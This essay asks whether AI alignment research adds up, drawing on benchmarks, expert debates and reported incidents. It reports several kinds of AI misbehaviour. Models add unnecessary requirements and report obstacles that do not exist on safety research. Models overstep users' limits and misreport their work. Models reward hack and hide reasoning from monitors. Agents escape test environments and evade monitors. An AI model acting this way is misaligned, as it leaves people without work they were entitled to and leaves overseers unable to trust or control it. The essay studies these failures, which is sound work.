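The attempts would probably not be independent, because a method that works once is more likely to work again. A long series may therefore be less dangerous than the table suggests. But halving a large risk is not enough if people have to face it many times.

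### What would count as evidence

Researchers can measure how much of what they learn from one system applies to the next, provided both are safe to test. Before examining a new model, they could use their work on the previous one to predict which failures they will find and which remedies will still work, then count the surprises. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay said it would be important evidence if safety researchers at the leading companies believed they could learn a great deal from one model to the next.

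If a remedy carries over between two similar models, that is little evidence that it would carry over between models much further apart in capability. For a harder test, researchers could develop a remedy on a much weaker model and then apply it, unchanged, to the strongest one they can safely study. If remedies failed more often as the gap in capability widened, researchers could estimate how large a gap they could safely cross.

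These tests work only if a model behaves in them as it would elsewhere. The AI Futures researcher compared a capable AI system to a space capsule whose software runs differently when it detects a test. Researchers could measure part of this effect by comparing the model's behaviour in some tests with its behaviour in much more realistic ones. If they could also tell from the model's inner workings whether it had recognised a test, they would know which results to distrust. Without such checks, good results on weaker systems would look like steady progress whether or not they carried over to stronger ones.

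Even a perfect record would leave considerable doubt. The calculation for problems that have stayed unsolved for years also works for a run of successes. If remedies have carried over to *n* new models in a row, the chance that they will fail on the next one is

1 / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes, the estimated risk of failure is about 8%. It falls to 1% after 98 successes, which is still very high if failure means losing control for good. The formula also assumes that the next model will resemble the earlier ones, and Yudkowsky denies that this will be true of the first model able to take over.

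A theory that explains why a remedy works can justify much more confidence than a count of successes. NASA understood gravity and rocket engines well enough to predict what would change between a rehearsal and the real landing, so it did not need 98 practice landings on the Moon. Yudkowsky argues that good engineers attempt a project with no second try only when they already know clear reasons why it should work. For AI, such a theory would have to predict how a system's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, and researchers could check those predictions on each new model before anyone's survival depended on them.

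## AI alignment: whether the research adds up

Some pessimists about alignment doubt that the field is moving towards a solution, whether or not people get a second try. In 2023 Nate Soares, who later wrote a book with Yudkowsky, said that alignment researchers "don't seem to stack". He thought that the best researchers each had their own vision, which others could not easily take up, so putting two of them together did little to bring a solution closer. He concluded that the field needs many years of sequential work, which extra people can't replace.

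Suppose alignment would take 20 years at the field's present size, and half of the work has to happen in sequence. Doubling the number of researchers would cut the time to 15 years, and no number of researchers could bring it below ten.

### What survives the central discovery

Wentworth made a related argument in 2025, with a story about friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. While one looks for the main route, another works out the best road between two towns on the coast. The first friend then finds that they should take an inland motorway, so the second friend's work is useless. Wentworth thinks alignment has a similar hard central problem, and that small contributions are worthless unless they still help once somebody has solved it.

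Greenblatt replied that many fields do not have this problem. People who make AI systems more capable work separately on training data, network designs, faster code and better chips, and their improvements mostly multiply. If five teams each make training 10% more efficient in a different way, the combined gain is about 61%, because 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61. He also gave medicine, mechanical engineering and computer chess as examples.

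Wentworth answered that these fields had already solved their central problems and had only small improvements left to make. Greenblatt accepted that this might be true, but pointed out that many people in deep learning did not notice when their field's central problem was solved. If researchers can't tell which stage their field is in, they can reasonably bet on methods that aren't obviously sufficient.

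A mechanical engineer who joined the discussion said that both descriptions can fit the same field. The design of a surgical robot may depend on one decision, such as which tools it must hold, and if that decision is wrong, the rest of the design work is wasted. Robotics as a whole looks more like an accumulation of small advances, though over any five years one or two obstacles tend to hold it back. Gearboxes were once among them, and batteries and machine vision are now.

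Wentworth and Greenblatt still disagree about how long today's methods will remain useful. Wentworth is sure that something will replace them before superintelligence arrives, and can't think of an alignment technique that would survive the change. Greenblatt thinks developers might not need new methods before AI systems can take over all the research from people. He estimates that careful, laborious use of current methods could cut the risk of handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%. Even if he is right that small contributions add up, they may not reduce the risk enough.

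### Estimating how much is done

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to measure the field's progress by the work that has gone into it. It uses a difficulty scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". Its estimates of the person-years spent on each of the middle three come from AI chatbots, which gave 15,000 to 30,000 for steam-engine safety over two centuries and 3.3 to 3.7 million for rocketry up to the end of Apollo.

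The combined estimates of the work done so far on AI safety and alignment range from 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. The author then looked up how far the two older projects had got after the same amount of work.

| Person-years | Steam-engine safety | Rocketry |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 | About 1870: the outline was clear, but 75–88% of the work remained | 1945: German V-2s had flown 200 miles |
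| 10,000 | 1880–90: close to done | About 1950: American teams were testing captured V-2s |
| 27,000 | 1895 or later: done or nearly so | 1954: most informed people thought a Moon landing was decades away |

The author thinks alignment is less advanced than steam-engine safety was at this stage but more advanced than rocketry was, so its difficulty probably lies between theirs. The essay's main estimate is that alignment is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% without the more routine work. The author calls this estimate a gut feeling, and it doesn't follow from the table.

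The field has grown by about 20% a year. If progress is proportional to total effort and this growth continues, the share done after *t* years is

share now × 1.2*ᵗ*

If the field has done 10% of the work so far, it would reach about 25% in five years and finish in about 13. If it has done 20%, it would reach 50% in five years and finish in about nine. With growth of 50% a year from now on, the five-year figures would be about 40% and 80%. The author hopes there will be at least five years before AI matches people generally, and concludes that the field is not on track.

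The inputs are very uncertain. One of ChatGPT's estimates of the work so far was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years, while one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. The author could not find a clear reason for the difference. About two-thirds of the total for steam engines is the work of boiler inspectors, who mostly applied what others had discovered.

A more serious weakness is that effort, like money spent, does not measure progress. Historians can say that steam-engine safety was 12 to 25% done in 1870 only because they know how much work it eventually took. The same method gives an estimate of 3,000 to 6,000 person-years of work by mathematicians on P versus NP, which is still unsolved. The author concedes that if alignment also needs a discovery that few people are working on, much of the work so far may have been wasted. But the author argues that safety in most fields comes from many layers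 of precautions, which is also Greenblatt's view of progress.

### What the tests of AI systems measure

Tests of how AI systems behave are closer to a real progress measure. On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public tracker of such tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score without doing what the task requires. The company funds its public tests itself, although it also does private work for AI developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

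| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The large differences suggest that developers can reduce cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found further evidence for this when it tested models' hacking skills. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, but that cheating showed no clear trend as models became more capable. AISI infers that how developers train a model matters a great deal. This is encouraging because cheating need not increase with capability, but it also means that greater capability alone won't make models honest.

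Even the lowest rate in the table may be too high. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan recommends aiming for very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. A model that had 100 independent chances a day and took 0.8% of them would cheat at least once on 55% of days. At a rate of 4.1%, that rises to 98% of days.

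The rates also depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 11% on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports that the next most honest model on CheatBench scored 39%, Gemini 75% and Grok 78%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models, including some much older ones, and found rates of only 0 to 13.9%. Researchers can therefore measure progress only by repeating the same kind of test for years, as CASP did for proteins. Gray Swan's tracker is too new to show a trend.

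### Three versions of Astra

OpenAI's Astra models provide a short series of results from one developer. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests and worse on others. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, it set off about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that AISI also tested whether the models would attack outside targets that their instructions did not cover. GPT-6 Astra did worse on this test, completing a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate fell substantially when AISI told the model that anything not listed was off limits.

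OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI also wants its models to persist when a task gets hard, and a more persistent model may also overstep users' limits.

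GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model became more capable, gaining 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. Mowshowitz argues that level alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because alignment gets harder as models become more capable.

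OpenAI's tests provided useful feedback because they stopped a release and gave researchers a fault to investigate. But the results do not show steady progress, since alignment got worse in one version and then returned to roughly its earlier level. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

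Failures outside the tests have also provided feedback. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. In September, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI could study both failures because neither was final.

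### Models that recognise a test

A low rate of misbehaviour means less if a model can tell that someone is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, researchers will observe a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *m*

With *m* at 10% and *a* at 50%, they see misbehaviour in 5% of tests. If the next model recognises 90% of tests but is otherwise unchanged, they see it in 1%. This looks like a fivefold improvement, but the model misbehaves just as often when it thinks nobody is testing it.

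Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to Forkast. If that were the true share, *m* would be 1.7 times the observed rate. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and if the true share were 95%, *m* would be 20 times the observed rate. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes Apollo as concluding that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI found even more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

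Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in altering its reasoning in particular ways when OpenAI told it to in 60.9% of cases at one range of lengths, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence of models evading monitors comes from tests where it told them to. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

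Training models to pass these tests could make the tests less reliable. If developers reward a model whenever it behaves well in a test, they reward both honesty and skill at spotting tests. Test scores would then be misleading, like the straight-line distance that led robots into dead ends. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, thinks models may already learn in training to evade monitors because doing so is an efficient way to earn rewards.

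Researchers can measure progress better by planting faults in models deliberately. They call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In November 2025 Anthropic created one by deliberately training a model carelessly. It usually behaved well, but it persistently tried to reward hack and would lie and sabotage code to keep doing so. Teams also compete to find out what is wrong with such models without being told. The organisers know the answer, so they can score each method and keep the best. These contests are the closest thing alignment has to CASP, the protein structure prediction contest. But they measure how well people find faults that someone knew how to create, in models weaker than the ones researchers fear most.

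### Researchers who became less worried

Several researchers have concluded that alignment is easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment.

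Researchers who are optimistic about alignment have good reasons. In 2019 prominent researchers still debated whether an AI system could ever learn to understand human values. Models that learned from human text then turned out to understand those values fairly well. Developers have also released many models, each somewhat better than the last, so they could adjust their safeguards as they went. Garriga-Alonso expects this to continue because new models cost too much and improve too slowly for any one of them to gain a decisive lead.

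The first of these reasons is mainly an achievement of people who were trying to make AI more capable. Alignment researchers benefited from it much as protein researchers benefited from work on language. So falling estimates of risk don't prove that alignment research adds up. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* reports that its author's estimate has at least halved, and attributes some of the fall to luck and to earlier worries that don't apply to language models, and some to real advances in alignment.

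The doubters mostly accept the good news but don't expect it to last. Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, says the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt was pleasantly surprised by some of the first methods for doing this, but he expects many things to fail once models are far beyond human ability. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't achieve it without regulation. He says they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors.

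Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso reached their conclusions before the security incidents of summer 2026. Those incidents support both the doubters' point that misbehaviour persists and the optimists' point that developers can fail and try again.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Many researchers hope that AI will do much of the remaining alignment work. If it can, the field would have a powerful way to make progress, because AI could make far more attempts than people could alone. Carlsmith argues that developers should first aim for AI systems that can safely match the best human alignment researchers. He thinks these would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence would be to build directly, and they could then help with the rest. He also thinks people may need AI's help, because if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while slow and scarce humans do all the safety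 work, safety will probably fall behind.

The hard part is telling good research from bad. Carlsmith distinguishes between checking the output, as a reviewer does with a paper, and checking the process that produced it. People usually rely on both. They trust a colleague's result partly because they believe the colleague was trying to get it right, but they have less reason to believe this of an AI system.

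Checking research works best when experiments can settle the question. Much alignment research can be tested this way, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating it. Conceptual research, such as arguments about how a future superintelligence would behave, is harder to check because often people can do little more than think about it. Human experts already disagree about which conceptual research is good. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work.

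Errors matter more when later research builds on them. Suppose half of an AI system's results are sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones. Three-quarters of the accepted results will be sound. A conclusion that depends on ten accepted results has only a 6% chance of resting entirely on sound work (0.75¹⁰). If reviewers could raise the sound share of accepted results to 99%, the chance would be 90%. Producing results faster doesn't help much if people can't check them, because mistakes accumulate along with sound results.

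Wentworth worries most about research that looks fine to a reviewer but isn't. He thinks people can safely hand the work over to AI systems only once they can recognise such research and ensure that each generation of systems builds an aligned successor, and that by then they would already have solved the core of the problem. Greenblatt replies that people may not need to check each result. They could decide whether to trust an AI system by examining its judgement in other areas, which is Carlsmith's process check.

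In August 2026 OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes added unnecessary requirements to safety research, dropped working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI reported the failure in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's finding that the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less, and that automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour.

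To measure the problem, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety version and 16% on the other, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* adds that the gap grew from almost nothing to six percentage points during one stage of training. OpenAI found no evidence of deliberate sabotage and thinks the most likely cause is excessive caution about tasks that seem risky.

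The staff became suspicious partly because one project had stalled for days with GPT-6 Astra and then moved quickly when they switched to another model. They could make that comparison because another model could do the work. If only one AI system can do a piece of research, nobody will know how quickly the research should have gone.
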